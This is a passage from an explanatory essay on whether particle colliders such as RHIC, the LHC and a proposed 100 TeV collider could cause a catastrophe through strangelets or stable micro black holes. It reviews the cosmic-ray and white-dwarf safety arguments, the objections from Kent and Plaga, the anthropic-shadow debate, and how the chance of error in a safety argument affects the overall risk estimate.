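This makes p, the probability that a collision produces a dangerous strangelet, less than 10⁻¹⁹. RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, so the risk would be below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of operation. Dar and colleagues concluded that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years, but that is how long it would take for the upper bound on the expected number of dangerous strangelets to reach one.

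Jaffe and colleagues thought this bound too cautious. They reduced the limit for RHIC's ten-year life from 2 × 10⁻⁸ to about 10⁻²¹ by counting iron as well as gold, and lower energies as well as RHIC's. The astronomical observations were the same, so the limit fell by a factor of more than ten trillion because of a judgement about which collisions were alike.

The method also gets weaker as collider energies rise, because higher-energy cosmic rays are rarer. The LHC's heavy-ion beams would have about 30 times RHIC's energy, and Dar and colleagues calculated that the safety margin would be about 53,000 times smaller. That would raise the upper limit on the risk to about 1 in 10,000 a year. They recommended finding better limits for the LHC or relying more on theory.

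### Kent's objections and the reply

In 2000 Kent, as a self-appointed devil's advocate, looked for ways the bounds in both analyses could fail. Jaffe and colleagues had said that only a "bizarre" pattern of strangelet speeds could remove the lunar bound. Kent replied that the bound would fail whatever the speeds if gold collisions made dangerous strangelets and iron collisions did not, because the Moon's survival would then not be evidence that RHIC is safe. Kent also questioned the assumed range of speeds and the formula for how many strangelets would survive in lunar soil, and found no argument that these assumptions were certain enough to support a bound as low as 2 × 10⁻⁶.

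Kent thought the weakest point in the supernova argument was the speed at which strangelets break up. The bound depends on the cube of that speed, so if strangelets broke up above a hundredth of the speed of light instead of a tenth, the bound would rise a thousandfold, to 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year.

The supernova bound might not cover short-lived strangelets. At RHIC, a strangelet would need to last only about a ten-millionth of a second to come to rest in solid matter and begin absorbing nuclei. In space, it would have to last until the gas around it became part of a star, which takes millions of years. Kent noted that strangelets lasting between about a millionth of a second and a million years could be dangerous on Earth yet have almost no observable effect on stars. The bound could also fail if strangelets became harmless after absorbing hydrogen, the main ingredient of interstellar gas, but kept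 growing after absorbing the heavier nuclei found on Earth.

A short lifetime does not weaken the lunar argument, because a strangelet on the Moon would reach solid matter just as quickly as one at RHIC. Strangelets would therefore escape both bounds only if they were short-lived and had some property that spared the Moon, such as forming only when gold hits gold. Jaffe and colleagues considered such a scenario highly contrived. Kent answered that scientists can normally ignore a hypothesis with a 1% chance of being true, but that even a one-in-a-million chance of error is far from negligible when the Earth is at stake.

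Kent raised a possibility that neither group had seriously considered. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless on Earth, but inside the Sun, gravitational pressure could force nuclei into it despite the electric repulsion. Someone would first have to send it there, perhaps in a spacecraft containing reused detector parts. Kent thought the risk was small, but the Moon's survival is not evidence against it, because a positive strangelet would not have harmed the Moon.

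In the first version of their RHIC review, in October 1999, Jaffe and colleagues wrote that cosmic-ray collisions provide "ample reassurance", a phrase Kent later quoted. After criticism, they revised the review in May 2000 and conceded that under worst-case assumptions there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the risk. They also said that the empirical bounds had never been central to their case, and that a gap in those bounds did not make strangelets more likely. Their confidence rested on the theoretical reasons why all four conditions were unlikely to hold.

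This is a reasonable reply, and Kent agreed that the objections did not affect the theoretical arguments. But it gives up the claim that made the cosmic-ray argument so attractive, that we can know a collider is safe without trusting theories about what it might produce. For strangelets, the safety case still needed theory, which the natural record supported. The revised review also declined to say how small a risk would be acceptable, a question Kent took up in a separate paper.

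### What later collisions showed

RHIC's results have since supported two assumptions behind the cosmic-ray argument. By 2008, when Ellis and colleagues reviewed the LHC's safety, RHIC had collided both gold nuclei and copper nuclei, which are close to iron in weight. The same simple model described the particles produced in both cases. This supports using iron as a substitute for gold, which Kent had questioned. The particles' speeds were also spread at least as widely as Jaffe and colleagues had assumed in their lunar calculation. However, all these measurements are of ordinary particles, and a strangelet might behave differently.

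The model treats a collision as a furnace at about 1.6 trillion degrees and predicts how rarely anything large will form. Each extra proton or neutron in a nucleus multiplies the yield by about e^(−(m − μ)/T), where m is the energy in the particle's mass, T is the temperature expressed as an energy, and μ measures the excess of matter over antimatter. At the LHC, m is about 940 MeV, T is about 165 MeV and μ is close to zero, so each addition makes the nucleus roughly 300 times rarer. Ellis and colleagues estimated a chance of about 10⁻¹³ that the LHC's whole heavy-ion programme would produce even one ordinary nucleus of ten protons and neutrons. A strangelet of that size should be even rarer.

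They also expected the LHC to be less likely than RHIC to make strangelets. At higher energies the original protons and neutrons spread out more, which leaves less material in any one place to form a large lump. RHIC's data also counted against a rival theory in which the hot matter cools slowly and leaves strange quarks behind, because the matter flew apart too quickly, within about 10⁻²³ seconds.

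Direct searches provide much weaker evidence. RHIC's STAR experiment found no strangelets, which put the rate below one per million central (nearly head-on) collisions. If 10% of RHIC's planned collisions were central, that limit alone would still allow up to 20,000 strangelets. The much stronger conclusion depends on the furnace model, which physicists have tested on light nuclei and on particles with up to three strange quarks. Applying it to a strangelet with 22 strange quarks is a long extrapolation, but it starts from measurements of the same kind of collision and does not depend on the Moon's survival.

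## Cosmic rays and black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

Most public fear about the LHC concerned microscopic black holes. The simplest cosmic-ray argument, that the Earth has survived the same collisions, fails for one hypothetical kind of black hole. Physicists therefore based the argument on the survival of much denser stars instead.

According to general relativity, the LHC cannot make a black hole, because gravity between two particles is far too weak. Ellis and colleagues point out that a proton collision there releases about as much energy as two colliding mosquitoes. But some theories add extra dimensions of space, too small to notice, in which gravity is much stronger at short distances. The *Planck mass*, the energy at which gravity becomes about as strong as the other forces, could then be a few TeV (1 TeV is 1,000 GeV) instead of more than 10¹⁵ TeV. In that case the LHC, designed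 for collisions of 14 TeV, might produce black holes.

In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, the legal scholar Johnson (2017) recounts how the argument that colliders are safe changed. In 1999 physicists assured the public that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might. A 2003 CERN report concluded that any such black hole would evaporate at once, but the next year a pioneer of the theory of evaporation questioned this, and CERN commissioned more work. The main result was *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano 2008), a long analysis that took nine months to prepare. Ellis and colleagues relied on it in their report.

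### Why black holes should evaporate

Stephen Hawking calculated in the 1970s that black holes emit radiation and so lose mass. Nobody has observed this radiation, and Giddings and Mangano concede that parts of the original derivation rest on apparently invalid assumptions. Several later derivations reach the same result without those assumptions. Giddings and Mangano quote the physicist Unruh, who wrote that "despite the shaky derivation, the effect is almost certainly right".

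They also give a more general reason. In quantum mechanics, any decay happens sooner or later unless a conservation law forbids it. Ordinary particles could carry away all the conserved properties of a black hole made from two colliding quarks, so the black hole should break up into such particles. They estimate that this would take about 10⁻²⁷ seconds.

Giddings and Mangano then assumed that all of this was wrong, and asked whether a black hole that never evaporated could harm the Earth.

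### Where the comparison with the Earth fails

The most energetic cosmic rays produce collisions of more than 100 TeV when they hit the Earth, so nature already makes whatever the LHC can make. But as with strangelets, the difference in speed matters. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would enter the Earth at nearly the speed of light. Most black holes made by the LHC would escape, but a few might move more slowly than the Earth's escape velocity of 11 km per second and remain trapped. The Earth's survival is therefore reassuring only if the Earth would have stopped the fast black holes too.

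If cosmic rays have produced black holes, the Earth would have stopped many of the electrically charged ones. Most would start with a charge because they would form from quarks, which are charged. Physicists know from experiments with other particles how a fast charged object loses energy in matter. The loss depends on the object's charge and speed, not on what is inside it. Giddings and Mangano calculated that the Earth would stop charged black holes with masses up to about 7 TeV, and that the Sun would stop ones well over 100 TeV. Both bodies have survived for billions of years, so charged black holes are not a danger.

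A neutral black hole would interact only through gravity and might hit a single particle while crossing the Earth. To slow down, it would need to travel about 3 million km through matter as dense as the Earth, which is more than 200 times the Earth's diameter. It would also pass through the Sun. For neutral black holes, the equivalent fraction f is therefore zero, and the 3 × 10²² cosmic rays that have struck the Earth provide no evidence of safety.

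A black hole that was both stable and neutral would be very odd. It would have to lose its charge by creating pairs of particles in the strong electric field around it. This process depends on much the same quantum principles as evaporation, and Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which one happens without the other. Ellis and colleagues add that a black hole crossing the Earth would absorb protons more readily than electrons, and so become positively charged again. But Giddings and Mangano could not strictly rule out a stable, neutral black hole, so they looked for a better baseline.

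### Why dense stars are a better comparison

A white dwarf is the remnant of a burnt-out star, with about as much matter as the Sun packed into a ball the size of the Earth. Whether it can stop a black hole depends on how much material lies in the black hole's path. A column with a cross-section of one square centimetre through the centre of a white dwarf as heavy as the Sun contains about 13 × 10¹⁵ grams, roughly two million times as much as one through the Earth. With two extra dimensions, stopping a 14 TeV black hole takes at most 6.5 × 10¹⁵ grams in such a column. With three, it takes about 20 × 10¹⁵ grams, which requires a white dwarf at least 1.1 times as heavy as the Sun.

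Cosmic rays would also have to make enough black holes. The case is least favourable if all the rays are iron nuclei, because each nucleus shares its energy among 56 protons and neutrons. Even then, Giddings and Mangano found that a white dwarf would trap more than 5,000 black holes in ten million years. With the most pessimistic assumption about the energy lost in each collision, cosmic rays would still make more than 100 in the star in 50 million years. If we expect a star to have trapped 100, the chance that it has trapped none is e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The star's survival is then very strong evidence, if the calculation is right and a trapped black hole would destroy the star.

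How fast a trapped black hole grows depends on the *crossover radius*, the distance at which gravity changes from its strong extra-dimensional form to its familiar one. A black hole absorbs matter that comes within its capture radius, so it gains mass at a rate proportional to the square of that radius. While the capture radius is smaller than the crossover radius, the stronger gravity can make the black hole grow quickly.

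Beyond the crossover, the capture radius is proportional to the mass M, so the black hole gains mass at a rate kM², where k depends on the surrounding material. Growing from a mass M₀ to a very large one takes about 1/(kM₀), and the black hole is small for most of that time. Since M₀ is proportional to the crossover radius, doubling that radius halves the time.

Giddings and Mangano used this to limit the danger in two ways. If the crossover radius is below about 200 angstroms (an angstrom is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the size of an atom), a black hole would need more than 3 billion years to grow large in the Earth, even on assumptions chosen to make it grow as fast as possible. They considered this too slow to matter within the natural lifetime of the solar system.

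If the crossover radius is larger, a black hole could endanger the Earth sooner, but it would endanger a white dwarf sooner still, because it would grow about 19,000 times faster there. At 15 angstroms, it would consume the star in less than 5 million years, and at larger radii in even less time. White dwarfs are often far older than that, so black holes that grow this way cannot exist. The two limits overlap between 15 and 200 angstroms, so there is no crossover radius at which the Earth is at risk and dense stars are not.

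The result looks like this for different numbers of dimensions, counting time as one of them. The times for the Earth are minimum estimates.

| Dimensions | Time to consume the Earth | Time to consume a dense star |
|---|---|---|
| 5, in the most dangerous version | about 300,000 years | possibly only years (white dwarf) |
| 6 | tens of thousands of years | a few thousand years at most (white dwarf) |
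| 7 | 6 to 80 billion years | up to 80 million years (white dwarf) |
| 8 or more | about 100 billion years | up to about 10 million years (neutron star) |

Koch, Bleicher and Stöcker reached the same conclusion by similar arguments in *Exclusion of black hole disaster scenarios at the LHC* (2008). Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano's analysis for its layered structure, in which the argument from dense stars is needed only if the arguments from evaporation and from charge both fail.

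### Magnetic fields and the eight white dwarfs

Dense stars have strong magnetic fields, which could invalidate the comparison. A charged particle radiates energy as it moves through such a field, so the most energetic cosmic rays may lose much of their energy before reaching the surface. For a typical white dwarf with a field of a million gauss (the Earth's is about half a gauss), a proton arriving at right angles to the magnetic axis would have at most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ electronvolts left. This maximum is inversely proportional to the square of the field. Giddings and Mangano wanted to include rays of up to about 10²⁰ electronvolts, so they needed stars with fields below a few hundred thousand gauss.

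They named eight white dwarfs that are heavy enough, old enough and only weakly magnetic. Their ages range from about 100 million to 2.5 billion years. The mass of the oldest is in doubt because another method gave a lower figure.

Giddings and Mangano offered the eight stars as examples from larger surveys, and even one suitable star would be enough to support the safety argument if it should have trapped thousands of black holes. A greater weakness than the small number of stars is that all eight depend on the same calculation of how a black hole slows down, so more stars of the same kind would not help if that calculation is wrong.

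Neutron stars are denser still and would stop a black hole within a fraction of a millimetre. But their magnetic fields are at least about 10⁸ gauss, which leaves an incoming proton barely enough energy to match an LHC collision. Giddings and Mangano suggested two ways round this. Cosmic rays could hit a companion star and make neutral black holes there, which would cross the magnetic field freely and strike the neutron star. Alternatively, high-energy neutrinos, which have no charge, could make black holes in the neutron star directly. The first method works less well if most cosmic rays are heavy nuclei, and in 2008 nobody had yet measured the neutrinos that the second requires. Giddings and Mangano therefore accepted that the evidence from neutron stars did not definitively exclude every scenario.

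Ellis and colleagues left these complications out of their discussion of black holes. They treated white dwarfs and neutron stars together as "very robust empirical evidence" and concluded that black holes present "no conceivable danger". Giddings and Mangano had made the slightly weaker claim that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". A report for the public has to simplify, but magnetic fields determine which stars count as evidence, and Ellis and colleagues did not mention that most of the support comes from white dwarfs with unusually suitable properties.

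### Plaga's objections

The astrophysicist Plaga raised two objections in *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (2008). The first used a theory by the physicists Casadio and Harms, in which small black holes evaporate much more slowly than Hawking calculated but radiate more strongly as they grow. In Plaga's example, a black hole trapped in the Earth reaches a mass of about 1 kg within milliseconds. Its radiation then pushes matter away, so it absorbs only as much as it radiates and stops growing.

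This black hole would never consume the Earth, but it would give off 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, about 1,300 times the heat that flows from the Earth's interior. Near the surface, that would be like a 12-megaton bomb exploding every second. In a white dwarf, it would increase the star's output by only about a ten-thousandth, and it would take more than ten billion times the star's present age to consume the star. Astronomers could not see this effect in a white dwarf, even though it would be disastrous on Earth, so the survival of white dwarfs would not show that such a black hole is safe here.

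Giddings and Mangano replied in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008). By Plaga's account, they calculated a power of 0.1 microwatts, smaller than his figure by a factor of 10²³, and said he had misapplied a formula for black holes without extra dimensions. Plaga answered that the formula came from Casadio and Harms and that the purpose of his example was to use it. Giddings and Mangano also considered it implausible that black holes this large could depart so far from Hawking's result.

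In *Possibility of Catastrophic Black Hole Growth in the Warped Brane-World Scenario* (2009), Casadio, Fabi and Harms then argued against catastrophic growth. Their conclusion depends on a critical mass in their theory, below which evaporation is unusually slow. If this critical mass is under 10,000 kg, the black hole evaporates before it can grow dangerous. Plaga's example assumed 190,000 kg. Casadio and colleagues maintained that larger values would require a Planck mass too high for the LHC to make black holes at all, while Plaga calculated that measurements of gravity at short distances still allowed such values. This exchange weakened the objection, since the theory's inventors did not expect a disaster, but their answer again relied on theory rather than on the survival of stars.

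Plaga's second objection concerns the lightest black holes. Giddings and Mangano assumed that a black hole weighs at least three times the Planck mass, because nobody can reliably calculate how a lighter one would behave. Plaga pointed out that lighter ones could still form, and that they might interact more weakly than expected and pass through white dwarfs. With two extra dimensions, weakening the interaction by less than a factor of ten could be enough.

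Plaga and Johnson both say the physicists' reply did not address every point, and Plaga says it omitted this one. The original analysis suggests a partial answer. A black hole absorbs matter in the Earth through the same gravity that slows it in a star, so one whose gravity is too weak for a white dwarf to stop it should also grow more slowly in the Earth. But the speeds in the two cases are very different, so the slowing and the growth need not be reduced equally. The objection shows that stars alone cannot exclude every possible black hole, but it does little to make a disaster likely, because the lightest black holes would also have to survive evaporation and lose their charge.

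### Who checked the argument

Opponents of the LHC went to court, but *The Black Hole Case* reports that by 2009 no judge had ruled on whether the collider was dangerous. A federal court in Hawaii dismissed one lawsuit for lack of jurisdiction in 2008, and CERN has immunity from legal process in its host countries.

Johnson argues that a judge who did hear such a case would struggle to find disinterested experts. Four of the five people who wrote the LHC safety report worked in CERN's theory division. One of them, Mangano, had co-written the analysis on which the report relied. His co-author, Giddings, did not work for CERN at the time but expected to take up a visiting position there. A judge might also need facts that only the experiment could supply, such as whether black holes evaporate.

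Johnson suggests that the changing safety case could be a sign that researchers were aiming for a particular result. Physicists gave up one reason for confidence after another but kept the same conclusion. In 2010 John Ellis, the first author of the safety report, told *Physics World* that such reviews had no scientific motivation and were a "foregone conclusion", because the cosmic-ray argument always answered the concern.

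The black-hole case is a poor example of Ellis's point, since the familiar cosmic-ray argument did not cover neutral black holes until Giddings and Mangano extended it. But Johnson overstates the change in CERN's position by writing that it stopped relying on evaporation. Both 2008 documents still give evaporation as a reason for safety, and add others in case black holes do not evaporate. The reviewers' connections to CERN are a good reason for outsiders to check the work, as Plaga did, but they do not show which step, if any, is wrong.

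### What the LHC's own record adds

The LHC has been colliding protons for physics since 2010, reaching 8 TeV in 2012 and 13 TeV in 2015. The Earth's survival since then is almost no evidence against the black holes that Giddings and Mangano studied, because even the fastest-growing ones would need tens of thousands of years to consume the planet. It is evidence against Plaga's version, in which the effects of a trapped black hole would appear in less than a second.

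The LHC's measurements are more useful. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, reported that the collider had found no sign of extra dimensions, and that its searches put the Planck mass above 3.5 TeV in the theories they tested. Giddings and Mangano's rule is that black holes can be described reliably only if they weigh at least three times the Planck mass, which would then be at least 10.5 TeV. Some of a collision's energy escapes as radiation, so a 14 TeV collision could make a black hole of at most 7 to 10 TeV, given the range of losses Sokolov and Pshirkov consider. The LHC therefore could not make the black holes covered by the rule, whether or not they evaporate. This does not settle Plaga's second objection, which concerns black holes lighter than three times the Planck mass.

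The comparison with cosmic rays also does not cover the machine's ordinary hazards. In September 2008 an electrical fault tore magnets from their mountings and released about six tonnes of helium into the tunnel. Sakharov (2026) writes in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* that the helium flow was substantially greater than in the worst credible accident in an earlier risk analysis.

### The margin for a 100 TeV collider

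CERN's proposed Future Circular Collider could eventually collide protons at 100 TeV. Cosmic rays also produce collisions at this energy, but much less often than at the Large Hadron Collider's 14 TeV. The energy a cosmic ray needs rises with the square of the collision energy, so matching 100 TeV takes a ray of about 5 × 10¹⁸ electronvolts, about 51 times the energy needed to match 14 TeV. The number of rays above a given energy falls roughly with the square of that energy, so these rays are about 2,600 times rarer.

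The collider that Sokolov and Pshirkov consider would make about 10¹⁸ collisions. About 10¹⁹ cosmic rays energetic enough to produce comparable collisions would have struck the Earth in its history. That is equivalent to only about ten such collider programmes, compared with a hundred thousand for the LHC. The equivalent would be fewer than ten if many of the rays are heavy nuclei.

Sokolov and Pshirkov repeated the black-hole analysis for this machine. They also corrected a simplification that would have made the earlier method miss 30% to 50% of the black holes that the Earth would trap. They found that charged stable black holes are still no danger, because white dwarfs would have stopped them in large numbers.

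The safety argument is incomplete for neutral black holes. In theories with two extra dimensions, they could grow fast enough inside the Earth to matter. If the Planck mass in these theories is below 7.3 TeV, at least one black hole should have stopped in a typical heavy white dwarf within a billion years and destroyed it. Above 7.3 TeV, the expected number falls below one, so the star's survival is weak evidence of safety. The collider could still make some black holes if the Planck mass were as high as about 14 TeV, although the Earth would trap only a tiny fraction of them.

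Better data on cosmic rays would do little to close this gap for white dwarfs. Even if every cosmic ray were a proton, the limit would rise only to 7.4 TeV, because heavier black holes are too hard for white dwarfs to stop. Neutron stars could stop them, but the evidence from those stars was weaker and gave a limit of at most 5.4 TeV. Sokolov and Pshirkov said that this evidence would improve if astronomers found old neutron stars in the dense gas near the centre of the galaxy, or measured a flux of neutrinos above 10⁵ TeV. When they wrote, the most energetic neutrino on record had an energy below 10⁴ TeV.

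There is time to make those observations. CERN's *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025) concentrates on protecting people around the electron-positron collider that would occupy the same tunnel first, and leaves much of the safety planning for the proton collider until its design is further along.

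## Selection effects and errors in the safety argument

The cosmic-ray argument relies on the Earth's survival as evidence that particle collisions are harmless. This evidence is subject to a selection effect, a distortion that arises because only some outcomes leave observers. If a collision had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to observe the result. A larger number of past collisions would not remove this distortion.

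### Disasters that leave nobody to notice

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argue in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that nearly four billion years of life on Earth do not show that planet-sterilising disasters are rare. Suppose some disaster sterilises a typical region of space every 10,000 years. Almost every planet would lose its life early, but any observers would live on one of the few that had escaped. They could look back on billions of years without a disaster and feel safe, although one would probably strike them soon.

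They therefore looked for objects whose destruction we would have survived. A planet that turned into a black hole would still pull on its neighbours, so astronomers can tell that no planet from Mercury to Neptune has become one in 4.6 billion years. Astronomers have also watched planets pass in front of other stars, and have found many stars more than ten billion years old. A star would capture stray black holes or strangelets more easily than a planet, so old stars are especially good evidence.

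The white dwarfs in the black-hole argument and the supernova counts in the strangelet argument avoid the selection effect in the same way. It is less clear whether the Moon does. Tegmark and Bostrom note that a collapsing body might throw out particles that destroy its neighbours. If the Moon, our nearest neighbour, had collapsed in this way, we would not be here to observe it. But a chain reaction that spread through space more slowly than light would leave growing dark patches in the sky, and astronomers see none.

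None of these checks works for vacuum decay. A bubble of decayed vacuum would expand at almost the speed of light, so it would destroy us at the same moment we saw a distant star disappear.

### The date of the Earth's formation

Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age as indirect evidence that vacuum decay is rare. If decay were common, few regions of space would last long, and most observers would live on planets that formed early. But the Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang.

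Let τ be the average time before a disaster reaches a given place. The chance that a region lasts for a time t is then e^(−t/τ). If τ were one billion years, a region would be e⁴, or about 55, times less likely to last until the Earth's formation than until four billion years before it. The time observers then take to evolve is unknown, but it does not affect this ratio because it reduces the chances of early and late planets by the same factor.

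Tegmark and Bostrom combined this formula with an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each date. If τ were less than 2.5 billion years, an observer would have less than a 5% chance of living on a planet that formed as late as ours. At 99.9% confidence, τ is more than 1.1 billion years, which puts the risk of a natural disaster of this kind below about 10⁻⁹ a year. They relied on the RHIC safety review's claim that natural events would trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators, so they divided this limit by 1,000 to put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² a year.

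Kent raised several objections in December 2005, in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*. One was that an asteroid cannot destroy a planet that does not exist yet, so a high rate of asteroid impacts would not favour planets that formed early. Kent withdrew the comment two days later. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and use the formation date mainly for vacuum decay. A bubble of new vacuum would prevent later planets from forming, so the calculation makes sense for that risk.

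Kent had also questioned the factor of 1,000, because the most cautious assumptions in the RHIC review supported a factor of only ten, which would raise the limit to 10⁻¹⁰ a year. For vacuum decay alone, the factor is far larger because natural collisions vastly outnumber RHIC's. Even at the 99.9% limit, we would expect only about a dozen natural decays to have reached us in 13.7 billion years. Allowing for a dozen instead of one raises Jaffe and colleagues' limit for RHIC from 2 × 10⁻³⁶ to about 2.5 × 10⁻³⁵, which makes no practical difference.

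### The anthropic shadow

Disasters that kill most but not all observers may also distort the record. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, considered a disaster that has a probability P of happening in some past period, and a probability Q that humanity survives it. People exist afterwards if there was no disaster, which has probability 1 − P, or if there was one and they survived it, which has probability PQ. The chance that the survivors find a disaster in their past is therefore

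PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

In their example, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 200 planets like ours, 100 would have an eruption, and people would survive on ten of those and on all 100 of the others. Only ten of the 110 planets with people, or about 9%, would have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption, 50%, is 5.5 times as high.

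The ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence" in estimates based on history for events that would certainly kill everyone. They call the missing part of the record the *anthropic shadow*. For example, no geologist could find the crater of a 100 km asteroid that struck within the last million years, because nobody would have evolved or survived to look for it.

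They expect the bias to affect estimates that rely mainly on evidence from the Earth, such as those for asteroid impacts and giant eruptions. Evidence that doesn't depend on the Earth's history can reduce it. Telescopes can count the asteroids that might hit us, and a survey of nearby stars shows how likely one is to pass close to the Sun. The Moon's craters are of limited help because they are hard to date and most of the large ones come from an unusually violent period about four billion years ago.

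Ćirković and colleagues criticised the LHC safety report for citing the age of the solar system as evidence of safety. This criticism does not affect the report's argument from white dwarfs.

### Survival may be good evidence after all

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that no correction is needed. Suppose humanity has lived through n periods, and k of them contained an eruption. The probability of this history is

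C × Pᵏ × (1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × Qᵏ,

where C is the number of possible orders of the eruptions. To estimate P, we ask which value makes the history most likely. The factor Qᵏ is the same for every value of P, so it makes no difference. The rest is the formula for a coin that lands heads k times in n tosses, and the best-supported value of P is simply k/n, the observed frequency.

Suppose the record shows one eruption in eleven periods, Q is again 10%, and the true chance of an eruption per period is either 1/11 or 1/2. Among people who survive all eleven periods, a record of exactly one eruption is about four times as common if the chance is 1/2 as if it is 1/11, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues describe. But humanity would have a 39% chance of surviving that long if the chance of an eruption were 1/11, and only a 0.14% chance if it were 1/2. Survival therefore favours 1/11 by about 280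 to 1, and survival and the single eruption together favour it by about 70 to 1. Thomas thinks that believers in the shadow leave out the evidence from survival.

The disagreement is partly about whether we resemble a biased sample. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns nothing about the diet from finding that none has had a fatal heart attack. If the researcher had instead chosen ten young people on the diet at random, and all had lived to 100, that would be good evidence for the diet.

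Thomas imagines a Martian, Jill, who could have watched from a safe distance if the Earth had been destroyed. She can clearly treat the Earth's survival as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, can know everything Jill knows about its history. They differ only in who they are, and Thomas sees no reason why that should affect their estimates of volcanic risk.

This is persuasive for the eruption model but depends on a disputed assumption. Jill uses the ordinary rule that if a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, we should be 50% confident that it will. Some theories of how to reason about one's own place in the world change this rule when the result affects how many observers exist. Thomas defends the ordinary rule and expects others to dispute it.

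The two sides disagree much more about the principle than about the numbers. Thomas applies the simple survival argument to vacuum decay. The rule of three puts τ above about 4.5 billion years, given 13.7 billion years without a decay. Tegmark and Bostrom's precaution lowers this limit to 2.5 billion years at the same level of confidence, a reduction of less than a factor of two.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also found that the bias was usually small when they tested their limit on natural human extinction. Suppose a species typically goes extinct after 1,000 years but typically needs a million years to develop science. The rare species that develops science before going extinct must have done so unusually fast, so its scientists would look back on a record of only about 1,000 years. Our record of 200,000 years is therefore strong evidence against such a high extinction rate. If a single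 chance step produces observers, the bias can at most double the limit.

Their exception is a model in which developing science always takes a fixed time. If that time is close to 200,000 years, every species that develops science has survived at least that long, and they calculate that our own survival is almost no evidence about the extinction rate. They find such a fixed timetable implausible. Thomas says that even in this model our long survival is evidence, because it was less likely if the extinction rate was high.

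### When the safety argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues cite the selection effect as a flaw in RHIC's safety case that experts missed for five years while the collider was running. If Thomas is right, the safety case did not have this flaw and the correction was mistaken. Either way, capable researchers made an error in a published argument about the end of the world, so a low probability in a safety report is only as reliable as the argument behind it.

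Let X be the disaster, and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. The disaster can happen either when the argument is sound or when it is not, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Writing P(X|A) for the probability of X given A, we get

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

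The report gives only P(X|A). Even if it finds the disaster impossible, so that P(X|A) is zero, P(X) can still be greater than zero.

In the example Ord and colleagues give, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so we allow a chance of only one in a thousand that it is flawed. Even if it is flawed, we still think a catastrophe unlikely, and give it another one in a thousand. Then

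P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶.

The probability is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the report had given a probability of 10%, the same allowance for error would hardly change it.

If the safety argument contains an error, the true risk could be lower or higher than reported. But a reported probability of one in a billion can overstate the risk by at most one in a billion and could understate it by far more, so doubt about the argument nearly always raises the estimate.

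An argument can be flawed in its underlying theory, its model of the particular case, or its calculations. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. The designers of the American Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the relevant theory, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

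Nobody knows how often risk assessments contain serious errors. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received the scrutiny given to the leading ones. In hospitals, about 1% to 2% of drug doses are wrong, although lives depend on them. Physicists probably make fewer mistakes and have more time to check, but Ord and colleagues doubt that physicists are many orders of magnitude more reliable.

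### Thirty steps at RHIC and a limit for the LHC

Dar and colleagues used an argument about strangelets and supernovae to put RHIC's risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in that argument. If each step has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)³⁰, or about 0.3%. Ord and colleagues say this would easily overshadow the risk estimate.

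That comparison needs one more step, because 0.3% is the probability of an error, not of a disaster, and most errors would leave the Earth safe. For the error term to be as small as 2 × 10⁻⁹, the yearly chance of disaster given an error would have to be below about 1 in 1.5 million. It may well be that low, but Dar and colleagues' calculation cannot show this because it assumes that there is no error.

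For the LHC, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from the number of expected deaths that people might accept, which they call *l*. With 6.5 billion people alive, 6.5 × 10⁹ × P(X) must be no more than *l*. The total probability P(X) is at least as large as the error term alone, so

P(X|not A) × P(not A) ≤ 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ × *l*.

If the limit is 1,000 expected deaths, the error term must be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the safety report had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being seriously flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought it too bold to assume so low a figure without an argument for it. They concluded that the 2008 safety report should not be the final word on the LHC's safety.

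### Does this reasoning forbid everything?

Ord and colleagues argue that the formula does not prohibit dropping a pencil, even though no argument that this is safe is certain to be sound. They say that nobody has suggested a plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world. Holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two remote possibilities cancel out.

The reply works for pencils, and it also implies that a critic of the LHC has to establish how much more likely a disaster is with the experiment than without it. Physicists have described ways a collider might cause one, so the possibilities do not cancel automatically. But a collider might also lead to a discovery that saves a great many lives. Kent, who usually favors caution, accepts that even a small chance of such a benefit counts for something.

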